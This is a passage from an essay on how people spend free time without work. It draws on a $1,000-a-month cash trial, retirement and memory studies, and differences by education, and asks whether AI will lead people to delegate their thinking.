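Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) studied how much people worked and what they did with their time when they were given money. They randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison. Participants were between 21 and 40 when they joined, so the trial is better evidence than retirement about people who would normally have decades of work ahead of them.

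Those who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to have a job. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Most of the freed time went to leisure, with smaller increases in activities such as travelling and managing money. The researchers found no significant effect on education or training overall, though younger participants may have been somewhat more likely to study.

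This is a mixed result for Danaher, who wrote his chapter before the trial began. Most recipients worked nearly as much as before, so they didn't become idle. But they don't seem to have put much of the extra time into improving themselves. They gained only about 11 minutes a day on average, which is too little for a degree course or for learning to play the cello well. Vivalt and colleagues could hardly have detected a change in how much people like to think from so little extra time.

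The payments also had an end date. A participant who left a job at 30 would have to explain the gap to employers at 33, when the money stopped, so it made sense to keep working. With a permanent income, people might work much less. They might also study more, if they could take a long course without worrying about rent, or less, if they studied mainly to get a better job. The second possibility matters because AI could remove many of those better jobs, which a qualification could still lead to during the trial.

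The lottery study and the trial provide little evidence about whether people with free time will delegate their thinking to AI. The Swedish players won their prizes long before ChatGPT, and the American payments ended in 2023, when chatbots were much less capable than they are now. Someone with a free afternoon then had to research the family history or plan the garden without much help, or leave it undone, whereas today they can ask an AI system to do most of the work. Even the time-use figures for 2025 don't show who used AI, or whether it did the thinking for them.

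### Schooling, jobs and old habits

People with different levels of education use their free time very differently. Among Americans aged 25 and over, those with a university degree read for 23 minutes a day and watched television for 2.2 hours. Those who had finished high school but not gone to college read for 11 minutes and watched television for 3.4 hours. The graduates read more even though they had about an hour less leisure a day.

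University may not be the reason. People who enjoy reading are more likely to go to university, and graduates tend to have less tiring jobs and more money for other pastimes. Younger Americans are also more likely to have degrees, and they watch less television. The figures cover workers as well as retired people, so they can't show how graduates spend their time once they stop working. Education made little difference to how much the Swedish winners cut back on work, so schooling may have more to do with what people do in their free time than with how much of it they want.

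The memory studies also suggest that retirement suits some people better than others. In the study by Sato and colleagues, the people who seemed to benefit most were more likely to be women, better educated, wealthier and in good health, and to have exercised before they retired. Manual and service workers tended to benefit less. In an American study from 2012, by contrast, longer retirement seemed to help only blue-collar workers, so the role of occupation remains unclear. The pattern for exercise is easier to understand, because people who already like walking or swimming know how they want to use some of their free time.

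Age at retirement may matter too. *Retirement as risk or relief?* reports that memory and reasoning improved among people who retired at 61 but declined among those who retired at 69. People who work until 69 may enjoy their jobs more and so lose more when they leave. But memory tends to decline at that age anyway, and these people chose when to stop, so retirement itself may explain little of the difference.

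Willingness to persist with a goal comes closest to the question of effort. Jeremy Hamm and colleagues studied 732 older Americans and found that, over nine years, memory declined more steeply in the retired women who gave up goals most readily, according to HealthDay (2020). Perhaps a job had given these women goals that they wouldn't have kept up alone. But memory loss could also have caused them to give up goals, since a person whose memory is getting worse has good reason to abandon difficult plans.

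If old habits matter this much, today's retired people may be a poor guide to a generation that never has to work. Someone who retires at 66 has had decades of deadlines, which may have taught them to like effort, according to the theory of learned industriousness. Those decades may equally have put them off effort, if wages reduced their interest in the work. A 20-year-old who never gets a job would not be influenced by work in either way, and would also start with different pastimes. Americans aged 15 to 24 play games for 53 minutes a day and read for 10, so their free time in old age may look more like the life Danaher describes than their grandparents' does. Some of those games take hours of planning, but a player who finds the planning tiresome can now ask an AI system what to do next.
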